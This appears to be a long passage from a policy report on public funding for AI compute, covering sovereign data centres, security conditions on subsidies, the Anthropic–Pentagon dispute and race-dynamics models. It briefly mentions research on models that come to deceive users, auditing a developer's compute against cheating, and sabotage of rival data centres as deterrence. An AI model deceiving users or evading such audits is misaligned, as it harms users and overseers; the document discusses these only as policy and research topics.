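A country that owns a large data centre at home also risks losing it to attack in a war, a risk it avoids by using a foreign supplier's distant servers. EnterpriseAM's *The AI race continues at full speed in the GCC* reported that the war with Iran showed data centres in the Gulf are exposed to attack, though investors have stayed with projects worth more than $80 billion. A government that wants protection from war as well as from sanctions would need a second site far away, possibly in another country.

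### Insurance and the Galileo precedent

A national data centre can be seen as insurance. It may cost more than renting abroad in normal years, but it keeps essential services going in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski compare it to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards it could still deny the service in an emergency. That possibility led Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars in total on their own systems. Europe funded Galileo despite being a long-standing US ally, because no promise of continued access was fully believable.

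Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, gave Europe more independence than most national AI projects can, because Europe built the satellites, whereas a typical "sovereign" data centre is full of American chips. A navigation signal also remains useful without getting much better every year. Galileo began offering services in 2016, 14 years after European ministers approved it, but a rival to today's best AI models would be obsolete if it took that long to arrive.

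Whether a domestic fallback is worth funding depends on its cost, the chance of a cut-off and the harm it would prevent. Suppose machines and staff for running open models cost a country $100 million a year, and there is a 10% chance each year of losing access to all American models for three months. The spending breaks even if the fallback prevents $1 billion of losses in each cut-off. That is about 0.1% of the three-month output of an economy the size of Britain's, so a country that used AI in its hospitals, banks and tax offices could easily justify the spending.

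A programme to keep up with the frontier developers might cost $5 billion a year or more. On the same assumptions, it would have to prevent $50 billion of losses each time the country was cut off to justify its cost. That is about 5% of three months' output. The case is weaker still if the country can have a decent open model for a fiftieth of the price, because only the additional losses that the larger programme prevents would then count as its benefit.

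The 10% and the length of the cut-off are both guesses. Sceptics can point out that the United States has never withdrawn all its AI models from an ally and would hurt its own companies if it did. The June order lasted less than three weeks, but at first it applied to all allies. Officials issued it because they were worried about security, not to punish anyone, so a country could be cut off without having a quarrel with Washington.

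### Does it improve a country's bargaining position?

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard, argues in *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* (2026) that a finance ministry should instead ask how much bargaining power an AI project would give it, and over whom. He takes the idea from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how states use their control of networks that others can't leave without serious harm, such as the system banks use for international payments. A state has leverage if breaking off the relationship would hurt the other side more. Using that leverage too often weakens it, because the other side starts looking for alternatives.

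Japan had this kind of power in 2019, when it restricted exports of three chemicals that South Korea needed to make chips and screens. The restrictions cost Japan no public money, but they led South Korean companies to turn to suppliers in Belgium, the United States and Taiwan. In 2024 a Japanese state-backed fund paid $6 billion for JSR, which makes one of those chemicals. Christoph argues that the purchase gave Japan little extra power, since it could already control JSR's exports by law.

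Switzerland's open model Apertus does badly on Christoph's test because Switzerland can't threaten to withhold a model that anyone can download. Christoph would instead pay for it from the research budget, or as an attempt to influence technical standards. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus on more than 10 million GPU-hours of public computing time, worth about $24 million at the March 2026 price for H100s, and released it in September 2025.

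Christoph is right that Apertus gives Switzerland no power to make demands of others. But a country also bargains better when it can refuse a bad offer. The canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted version outperformed one of Meta's Llama models at the task. If an American company doubled its price for translation or demanded the right to keep the documents, Ticino could refuse, and other governments' access to Apertus doesn't change that. Christoph accepts much the same reasoning when he recommends contracts that let a government change suppliers.

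A data centre adds to a country's ability to refuse a supplier only if it can take over the supplier's work. It would give the country little leverage if it had no suitable model, or if its staff had never run a model for thousands of users.

A large group of customers can have leverage without owning data centres. Macron warned at the G7 that American companies would lose value if foreigners came to doubt them. Foreign customers provide a growing share of those companies' revenue. But there is no good evidence that allied complaints ended the June order. Anthropic attributes the settlement to the new filter and to its own work with American officials.

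### Cheaper protection

Governments can get some of this protection without building a large national data centre. Small countries can negotiate with suppliers together. Christoph suggests that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the African Union and the Gulf Cooperation Council could do this for their members, which mostly bargain with the same companies separately. European countries already share supercomputers. Members of such a group would need to agree in advance who gets the machines first in a crisis, when all of them would want more than their share.

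A government can also write contracts that make it easier to leave a supplier. It can split work between suppliers, require data and models in a portable form, and have the supplier train government engineers. Christoph adds that this works only if the government has practised moving. No contract would have kept Fable 5 running in June, because the supplier was obeying the law. Having two American suppliers protects a customer against a price rise or a bankruptcy, but a single order from Washington could cut off both. To guard against that, the government needs at least one supplier outside Washington's reach, such as France's Mistral, or has to run an open model itself.

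A country could also train a modest national model. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) estimates what it would cost Brazil or Mexico to train a model about the size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model from December 2024. The estimates are $8 million to $14 million with H100s and $19 million to $32 million with older A100s, which are cheaper but so much slower that the country would need many more. Training for 150 days instead of 90 would cut the cost by about 40%, because fewer chips could do the work.

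These estimates are probably too low. They cover hardware and electricity but leave out staff, data and failed experiments. Malagon and colleagues assume a 16% Brazilian import duty on the chips, yet their results are almost the same for both countries. Adding the duty would raise Brazil's range for H100s to about $10 million to $16 million. They also assume that the chips would work at 55% of their maximum speed. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China, which implies less than a third of that efficiency. At the study's chip price, the hardware needed to finish the job in 150 days at DeepSeek's efficiency would cost about $33 million.

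Renting 2.8 million H100 hours at the March 2026 price would cost about $6.6 million. Renting makes sense for a single model, but a country worried about being cut off would have to do so before the crisis and keep some machines to run the model.

Brazil or Mexico could afford either sum, but DeepSeek-V3 is free to download. A national model of the same quality is worth paying for if it handles local languages or laws much better, if officials need to know exactly what went into it, or if the country wants engineers who could train another one in case the supply of open models stops. If the only aim is better Portuguese or Spanish, adapting an existing model for a few million dollars would usually be enough.

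## Can governments use funding to make AI companies more secure?

The American models that other governments fear losing access to are also worth stealing, and the companies that own them decide how well to guard them. A government can try to influence that decision by offering a company something it wants, such as land or a loan, if the company protects its models to a set standard. Governments often attach conditions to public money, but the difficulty here is finding something AI companies want enough to meet those conditions.

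### Why companies underspend on security

If a foreign spy agency steals a leading model, the developer loses some business, but other people may lose much more. The thieves could run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring and use it to break into the networks of hospitals or power companies. The developer mostly counts its own losses when it sets its security budget.

Suppose a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $10 billion, and a $500 million security programme would cut the chance of a theft by 10 percentage points. The programme would save the developer $200 million on average, so the developer wouldn't pay for it. But it would save society as a whole $1.2 billion, more than twice its price. In this invented case, any benefit worth more than $300 million to the developer would change its decision.

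Competition makes the problem worse. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued in early 2025 that American developers are racing each other, so one that spent enough to keep out China's best hackers would risk falling behind. Strict security also slows research, because researchers have to wait for permission to use model weights they could once copy freely.

This argument has limits, because developers have good reasons of their own to spend on security. A developer whose model leaks may lose its lead over its rivals, and a bank is unlikely to buy from a company that can't keep secrets. There is no reliable public estimate of how far developers' security spending falls short.

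### Special compute zones

IFP proposes that the government help companies build data centres in return for better security. The government would choose "special compute zones" where companies could build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts each. At the prices Jensen Huang gave in 2025, a 5-gigawatt cluster would cost $250 billion to $300 billion. Suitable places include federal land and the sites of retiring coal plants, which already have much of the necessary electrical equipment.

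Companies in a zone would get quicker permits, partly because officials would exempt activities with little environmental impact from lengthy reviews. Federal loans would help pay for new kinds of power plant that private lenders consider too risky. Officials would also use the Defense Production Act to prioritize orders for turbines and transformers. One senior official, an "AI data center czar", would coordinate this across agencies.

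In return, the companies that build, run or use the data centres would have to meet federal security standards. Including users matters because a developer that rents computing power, as Anthropic does, keeps its models in another company's data centre.

The standards include the top level of the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information. They also include the highest grade on a scale from CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, that rates how well an organization limits people and programs to the access a task requires. Others cover cloud services, software development and encryption hardware. IFP concedes that even together the standards would not fully protect an AI data centre against the most capable attackers.

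IFP wants a team from the Pentagon, the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and other agencies to test the data centres' security by regularly attacking them with the most sophisticated methods known. The agencies would also vet staff, help protect equipment shipments and advise on building design.

Congress and federal agencies have set similar conditions before. Companies that took money under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, had to show how they would protect their manufacturing secrets. They also had to promise not to expand some advanced work in China or Russia, and the Commerce Department can take money back from a company that breaks the terms. In 2009, electricity companies that received federal grants for modern grid equipment had to adopt cybersecurity plans.

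### What American policy has done since 2025

In January 2025, President Biden ordered something similar to IFP's plan. He opened federal land to AI data centres and set some security requirements for the companies. IFP complained that the order did too little to speed up permits, required clean energy, and set security requirements that were too weak.

President Trump addressed the first two that July but not the third. In *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), he revoked Biden's order and told agencies to support large data centres with loans, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy their output. A project can qualify if its sponsor commits at least $500 million or if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power. Trump also offered sites on military bases and on Interior and Energy department land. The law firm Pillsbury links this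 to the Energy Department's April 2025 request for companies' ideas about building AI infrastructure on its land.

Trump's order includes no requirement to protect AI models. Leases on military bases are subject to "security and force protection considerations", but those concern the safety of the base. Agencies could still add model security requirements to individual leases or loans, since the order doesn't forbid it.

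Some federal rules bind data centre builders whether or not they receive any help. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists foreign investment reviews, restrictions on foreign access to sensitive data, and export controls. These rules may keep a Chinese investor out of a data centre, but they don't require its owner to defend it against Chinese hackers. WilmerHale advises developers to find out who makes and updates their cooling and power equipment. The firm cites an October 2026 attack on French supermarkets, in which hackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of shops and forced some to throw away stock.

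Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, comes closer to IFP's ideas on security, but without the exchange IFP proposed. Section 4(c) gave defence, energy and intelligence officials until 3 October to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect their most advanced technology. The government may share warnings about attackers, help vet staff, carry out joint test attacks and pay for security research that companies can't do alone. It may also help stop rivals from training their own models on the answers of a better one, a practice called distillation that physical security doesn't prevent.

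The NSA's AI Security Center was to take part in these partnerships. The NSA now calls it the Super Intelligence Security Center and invites companies, universities and national laboratories to work with it. Companies can decline without breaking any rule or losing a loan or permit.

Other parts of the memorandum are stricter. Agencies must enforce its ban on companies disabling or altering military AI systems, through contracts or other means. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year, but the agency's head must report the exception to the White House within 30 days.

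A law firm writing on the legal website Mondaq expects these policies to become terms in government contracts. It also asks whether joining a planned reserve of private AI experts, though officially optional, will become an unspoken condition of working with the Pentagon. Joining the security partnerships could become one too. For now, the binding terms protect the government's use of a model, and help against theft is voluntary.

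| Measure | What companies get | What they must do | Does it bind? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biden's order, January 2025 | Federal land | Meet some security requirements | No longer; Trump revoked it |
| Trump's order, July 2025 | Land, faster permits, loans and grants | Nothing specific to protect models | Only if an agency adds terms to a lease or loan |
| NSPM-11 partnerships | Warnings, staff vetting, test attacks | Cooperate on security | No |
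| NSPM-11 contract terms | Government business | Leave the government's AI systems running and unaltered | Yes, once they are in a contract |
| June 2026 testing scheme | Government tests of hacking ability | Give access up to 30 days before wider release | No |
| Investment, data and export rules | Nothing | Limit foreign ownership and access | Yes, by law |
| IFP's zones | Land, permits, help with power | Meet security standards and pass test attacks | They would, but this is only a proposal |

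Trump created the testing scheme in a separate order on 2 June. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) notes that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed in May to let a Commerce Department centre test their unreleased models, as CNN's Gold reported. Such tests measure how dangerous a model could be, not whether anyone could steal it, though a worrying result is a good reason to guard the model better.

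### When a company would accept the conditions

A company will accept security conditions if the government's help is worth more to it than the cost of complying. The value of the help depends on what the company could do without the deal. If G is the profit from building with the government's help, A is the profit from the best alternative, and C is the cost of the conditions, the company accepts when G − A is greater than C. For example, the government gains no leverage by offering a free site in Nevada to a company that has an equally good one in Texas.

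Suppose a developer plans a one-gigawatt data centre for $50 billion, including $35 billion for chips. The developer could get power a year sooner by building on federal land, but the security conditions would raise the total cost by 5%, or $2.5 billion. The data centre would bring in $20 million per megawatt each year, about what the cloud company IREN earned on its recent three-year contracts.

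A year of operation would then earn $20 billion. Electricity and staff might cost $1 billion. The chips would lose $7 billion in value that year if they lasted five years, and the building would lose $1 billion if it lasted fifteen. Financing the project at 8% would cost another $4 billion. Starting a year early would therefore be worth $7 billion, so the developer would accept the conditions and come out $4.5 billion ahead.

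Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the decision.

| Case | Value of the earlier start | Cost of the conditions | Accept? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power a year sooner, 5% higher cost | $7 billion | $2.5 billion | Yes |
| Another site would be only three months slower | $1.75 billion | $2.5 billion | No |
| Revenue is $15 million per megawatt | $2 billion | $2.5 billion | No |
| Security also cuts output by 5% for five years | $7 billion | $7.5 billion | No |
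| Security raises the total cost by 30% | $7 billion | $15 billion | No |

Governments have the most leverage while computing time is expensive and power is hard to get. If rental prices for computing time fall, as they began to in November 2026, a year's head start loses much of its value. A government that wants to offer power connections in exchange for better security should therefore do so during the shortage.

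Protection against the most capable spy agencies, shown in the last row, might add 30% or more to the total cost. That would be worthwhile for the developer only if it got power more than two years sooner or the government paid for part of the security. The table leaves out the developer's own benefit from better security, which would make it somewhat more willing to agree.

### Why cash has little effect

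Five large American technology firms planned to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, or about $1.9 billion a day. The $9 billion requested for the spy agencies' chips would cover less than five days of that spending. Paying the companies an extra 5% on all their investment for security would cost $35 billion a year, more than the Pentagon requested for its own AI supercomputers and secure data centres in 2027.

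Cheaper electricity would give AI companies little incentive to improve their security. IFP put the cost of a data centre in 2024 at about $45,000 for each H100, or $11,250 a year over four years. The electricity to run the chip cost about $552 a year, so even free power would have saved the owner only about 5%. Getting power sooner matters far more. New transmission lines take ten years to build on average, according to IFP, and a company can't speed this up much by paying more.

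Permits and land are also valuable because they give companies something they can't get on their own. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reported CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states. If such votes leave companies with fewer places to build, a federal site with firm legal rights becomes more attractive.

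But a company that builds on federal land still has to deal with its neighbours, because the site needs water and roads, and its power lines may have to cross private property. IFP suggests that the government might use the Defense Production Act to override local zoning. That would be politically damaging after so many voters had said no, and the companies would probably get most of the blame. Local people may also want conditions of their own, such as limits on water use or protection from higher electricity bills. Each condition would add to a company's costs and leave less room for security requirements.

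Companies want scientific data from the Energy Department's laboratories, which hold decades of experimental records and can produce new data by simulating nuclear reactions and materials. These data are a better bargaining tool than the $150 million Congress gave the department to develop AI models with industry, which is about what the five firms invest in two hours. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* recommends strict approval and identity checks for anyone who uses a planned service for sharing the data. The partnerships also give spies more ways in, and CSIS warns that hackers may attack a careless company to get data they couldn't steal from a well-guarded laboratory.

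Governments also have some valuable intelligence about attackers that no one else has, but it makes a poor bargaining tool. If the NSA learned that Chinese hackers were inside a developer's network, refusing to warn the company because it had not signed an agreement would put the public at risk. Companies know this, so they would not believe a threat to withhold such warnings. Governments would do better to give urgent warnings unconditionally and attach conditions to land, permits and loans instead.

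### When the government needs the company

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much leverage the government has over a leading developer, although it was about military use of Anthropic's models rather than theft. During contract talks in early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The contract was worth up to $200 million, or about two days of Anthropic's computing bill in the summer of 2026.

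The Pentagon then used a much stronger threat than cancelling the contract. In March it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Trump also banned its products across the government. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

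Anthropic did not give way. In April it released Mythos Preview to around 40 organisations, saying that the model was too good at hacking for a wider release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using it. The military was therefore expanding its use of Anthropic's tools while its lawyers argued in court that those tools endangered national security. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was discussing wider use of the model with the company at the same time. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by June civilian agencies were asking for it too and getting no guidance from the White House.

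The NSA was still using Mythos in August under special exceptions. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cites New York Times reporting that the agency was using it to test the defences of American military networks and look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. In June, the Commerce Department's export order had temporarily cut off parts of the agency from the newer Mythos 5.

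The courts have disagreed about the designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one of them as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation.

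On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The government could badly damage Anthropic but could not get the terms it wanted, because agencies needed the model and had no equal substitute in April. Defense One notes that OpenAI and other developers have since released models with similar abilities, which gives the Pentagon better alternatives. The same problem would arise with a security agreement. If the NSA depended on a developer's model, officials would hesitate to close the data centre that ran it, even if the developer failed a security test. Smaller penalties, such as a higher interest rate on a loan, would be easier to impose.

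### Who checks, and which companies benefit

Security conditions do little if companies assess their own compliance. The Pentagon created CMMC partly because contractors that vouched for their own security often fell short of the rules, and government assessors now inspect companies that need its top level. IFP's test attacks would be a stricter check, since a company can complete all its paperwork correctly and still have weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

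The government also loses leverage once construction is finished, because it can demand repayment of a grant but can hardly take back the year's head start a company gained from its help. It could keep some leverage by giving help in stages. A site might get its first 200 megawatts when the design passes review, and more each time the data centre withstands a test attack. Companies would accept this more readily if the government published the standard for passing in advance and agreed to finish each test by a fixed date.

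The testers have their own interests. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wants access to all the models on the market. An agency that finds a weakness in a developer's defences might be tempted to exploit it, or to trade a good report for early access to the next model. A separate agency that doesn't use the models could judge the results, but it would need staff as skilled as the NSA's.

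Government help for very large projects mostly goes to very large companies, because only a few could pay for even part of a 5-gigawatt cluster. Security also has fixed costs, such as a round-the-clock monitoring team, and these weigh more heavily on small developers. Taxpayers could therefore end up strengthening the companies that already lead the market. The government could reserve part of each site for smaller developers to rent, so that they share the guards and the testing. That would help competition, but every extra tenant gives spies another way in.

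### Influence over how companies use their models

A government that can make a loan conditional on better security can also attach other conditions. The Pentagon demanded a say over what Claude would do and was willing to put Anthropic's other business at risk to get it. The next demand might be a condition of a compute lease that a developer can't do without.

The June memorandum gives officials wide discretion of this kind. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and those policies bar AI that embeds "ideological bias". Officials could try to use that clause against a company whose model gave answers they disliked. The memorandum also bars censorship and unlawful surveillance, but in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC dismisses the memorandum's promises on civil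 liberties as lip service.

The government has a reasonable argument too. Commanders need to know that a system will work in battle, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its armed forces operate. According to Fudan University in Shanghai, the Council on Foreign Relations links the ban on company shut-offs directly to the Anthropic dispute. A military customer's contract can settle how the military uses a model, but it doesn't follow that a developer should accept the same terms in return for a power connection.

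Congress could list in law the conditions that agencies may attach to land, permits and loans, and include only protections against theft, spying and sabotage. A company could then challenge any other demand in court. A challenge would be slow, as the Anthropic case shows, and a developer that needs electricity next year may prefer to accept the demand.

### Subsidy or regulation?

Congress could also require developers to protect their most capable models. Governments don't usually pay chemical plants to prevent explosions, and the companies that profit from powerful models can afford to guard them. A legal duty would put the cost on developers and their customers instead of taxpayers.

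IFP's argument about competition supports regulation at least as well as subsidy. If each developer underspends on security because its rivals do, a law that binds all of them would remove the disadvantage of spending more, and the government wouldn't have to subsidise them. Foreign developers would still escape the cost, and some American companies might build more of their data centres abroad. Congress could reduce that risk by applying the law to a company's models wherever it keeps them.

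A law would also cover developers that don't want the government's help. If five companies have models of similar ability and four accept strict security in return for land, a foreign spy agency can still steal the fifth company's model and get nearly the same capabilities. Even a company that takes the deal may keep copies of its weights in older data centres, so the conditions would have to cover every copy, not just those in the new building.

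Subsidy has some practical advantages. Agencies can put conditions in a lease without waiting for Congress, and they can tighten them in the next lease as attackers improve. Voluntary deals are the only kind that fits current White House policy, since Trump's June order rules out mandatory licensing. And companies can't buy some of what they need for the strictest protection, such as background checks that use intelligence files and tests by the NSA's hackers.

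Legal requirements and public help work best on different parts of the problem. A law could require every frontier developer to take precautions that are already well understood, such as limiting who can copy the weights and letting outsiders test its defences. Public help could then go towards protection against the most capable spy agencies. Companies can't achieve that level of protection alone, and it mainly benefits everyone else. The government would still have to offer companies something worth the extra cost of this protection, but it would no longer pay them for basic precautions.

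## Does public money for compute make the AI race more or less dangerous?

Better security protects a model from theft and helps its owner stay ahead of rivals. Whether that lead makes anyone else safer depends on how the rivals compete. People who worry about an "AI race" mean a contest in which companies or states cut back on safety because they fear that someone will overtake them. But developers can compete on price or reliability and still test their models properly before release.

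Public money for compute might bring new competitors into the AI race, protect a front-runner's models, pay for safety research, or fund a project that a foreign government takes for a weapons programme.

### How fear of losing cuts safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the race. Each team has a fixed level of ability and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest ability minus care builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI works equals the winner's level of care, so a winner at 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much the teams mind losing, from 0 (nobody cares who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

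Suppose two teams with enmity 1 know nothing about their own or each other's ability, which can range from 0 to 1, and both take 80% of full precautions. If one drops to 79%, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, and a win is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.8 of a point. The extra danger matters only if the team would have won anyway, which is half the time, so it loses 0.5 of a point. Both teams therefore keep cutting precautions until they reach 50%, where the gain and loss are equal. With five teams, each would have won anyway only a fifth of the time, so the extra danger matters less and they stop at 20%.

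The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster when ability ranges from 0 to 1:

| What the teams know | Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's ability, not even their own | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Everybody's ability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Nobody's ability, not even their own | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Everybody's ability | 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

In every row of the table, more competitors make the race more dangerous, and so does knowing more about them. A team that can see a rival close behind has to give up precautions to stay in front. But more competitors can lower the risk when teams know only their own ability. If ability ranges up to 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two such teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams give up precautions in that case, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

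These percentages are not forecasts. The model has one race and one winner, with no laws, no customers, and no small accidents that might scare people into being more careful. It also leaves out some of the reasons real developers have for secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, an independent evaluator, had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. The redactions may slow the race, but they also make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous it is.

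### Does the money add competitors?

A subsidised project can make the race worse in this way only if it gets near the front. When every team knows every other team's ability and enmity is 1, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. A lead of 0.3 allows 30% of full precautions. If public money moves the runner-up forward by 0.1, the leader's precautions fall to 20%. Money that helps a distant fifth team changes nothing. The second-best team is therefore the most dangerous one to subsidise, which is a problem for governments that want to encourage competition.

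Most public programmes are far from that position. According to CNAS, every model that governments outside the United States and China have paid to train from scratch is far behind the frontier. The EU's planned gigafactories could be an exception if one developer got most of a site's 100,000 chips.

Spending can also raise enmity without adding a serious competitor. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". After Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, Macron promised more money for French AI. In 2024, after two rounds of American export controls, China set up a third state fund for its chip industry, worth 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion). These moves fit a pattern of governments spending because other governments do. But each government also had ordinary economic reasons, and nobody seems to have measured whether such spending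 makes developers less careful.

Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals offering about $10 million, is more favourable to wider participation. The foundation argues that AI is more likely to be safe if more democracies shape it, and wants countries other than the United States and China to act as independent evaluators and check that others keep agreements. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' result, because a country can pay for inspectors without entering its own team in the race. The two are harder to reconcile when the same budget also pays for a national model meant to catch up with OpenAI's.

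### What a protected lead is for

A developer can lose its lead overnight if its model is stolen, though that lead may be shorter than people think. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Even a developer that prevented all theft would have only months to proceed cautiously before anyone could download a similar model.

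Most public evidence of AI theft concerns something other than the weights of the best models. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to benefit companies in China. In 2024 a customer's employee leaked the weights of an older model made by the French company Mistral. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect answers from Claude and train their own models on them. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a leading model's weights, but a spy agency that did so would be unlikely to disclose it.

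Protecting a lead makes the race safer only if the leader then slows down. In the model, the leader always does, because finishing early has no value in itself, but a real developer earns money every month it is ahead. In April, Anthropic used some of its lead for caution by letting only around 40 organisations use Mythos Preview. Yet it spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

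*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a developer could slow down in a way others can check. In its example, the company cuts the share of its compute used to make models more capable from 66% to 20%, and uses 51% to serve customers. Because the company keeps earning money, slowing down costs it less than shutting down would. It would log every job on its chips and publish the totals. With extra auditing, Dean and Larsen think the error could stay around 6% even if the company tried to cheat.

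Anthropic has moved a little in this direction. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company measures the division of its compute and plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. These steps are voluntary, and the division could change once a rival catches up. A government that helps pay to guard a leading developer's models would have good reason to ask for a firmer commitment, since otherwise taxpayers may only be helping the company to race.

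### Computing time for safety research and official tests

Safety research could make the race less dangerous by reducing how much progress a team gives up for each precaution. In the model, halving that loss would lower the risk from 50% to zero with two teams that know nothing, and from 67% to 42% with two teams that know everything. Halving the teams' enmity would have the same effect, but funding research is easier than reducing enmity between rivals.

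Public compute for safety research makes the AI race less dangerous only if developers adopt the results, and if the results reduce the danger more than they add to it by speeding up the race. For example, training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research. It made the models less likely to produce abusive text, but also much easier to sell.

The sums for such work are small. The AI Security Institute has priority access to Britain's public supercomputers but doesn't seem to publish how many GPU-hours it uses. Its largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, started in July 2025 with £15 million. It offered grants of up to £1 million each and up to £5 million of Amazon cloud credits. By February 2026 the programme had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had selected 60 projects in eight countries. At the March 2026 contract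 price for H100s, £5 million would buy about 2.9 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported using to train V3. The credits would buy fewer because Amazon charges more.

The chipmaker Nvidia made a bigger offer in October 2026, promising British safety researchers $50 million of computing time a year for five years, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). The recipients include groups at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London. They will use some of the computing time to test AI agents, systems that act on their own, and look for ways to limit the risks, according to trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026). At early December's short-term price of $8.92 an hour, $50 million would rent about 640 B200s for a year. The actual amount of computing depends heavily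 on the hourly price Nvidia uses to value its gift. Researchers who depend on the gift may find it awkward to recommend slower chip sales.

Plenty of useful work needs far less compute. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* offers outside researchers free use of 80 A100s, about 1.5% as many chips as Isambard-AI has. In August, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits per project for safety work on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). A graduate student can study how a small model comes to deceive its users, or whether a safeguard survives further training, on a few chips. The institute's own study of political persuasion, published in *Science*, found that a model's persuasiveness depended more on how developers trained and instructed it after its initial training than on its size, so a researcher could follow up much of that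 work with a small model.

Researchers need large models when what they want to test appears only in those models, or when a method that worked on a small model might fail on a large one. Just loading the open model Kimi K3 would take up nearly half of the accelerators in the Center for AI Safety's cluster, and retraining it would take several times as many.

More chips don't give an official tester access to a closed model such as Claude, because its weights stay on the developer's servers. The tester needs the developer's permission and enough money to pay for the model's output. The bill can be large, because models do better on hard tasks when they can work for longer. The institute found that raising the limit in its simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. If tokens cost $5 per million, one attempt using all 100 million would cost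 $500, and ten such attempts at each of 40 tasks would cost $200,000. A public body could easily afford that once, but it would struggle to repeat the tests for every new release and every safeguard.

Official tests also make the race safer only if someone acts on a bad result. Britain's institute cannot stop the release of a model, so its influence depends on developers wanting its advice and on governments reading its reports.

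### When a data centre looks like a weapon

A foreign government can't tell from a satellite photograph whether a data centre is running a chatbot, a cancer study or a program that plans cyberattacks. American plans give it some grounds for suspicion. The Pentagon calls its computing programme "AI Arsenal", and some of the Energy Department laboratories getting new AI machines also design nuclear weapons.

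A publicly funded facility would make the race more dangerous only if a rival believed it could give its owner a decisive advantage and was able to respond. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would respond with sabotage, starting with cyberattacks and moving to strikes on the data centres if those failed. They think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, as nuclear deterrence does. That requires each side to judge correctly how close the other is to a breakthrough, and even people inside the companies disagree about that.

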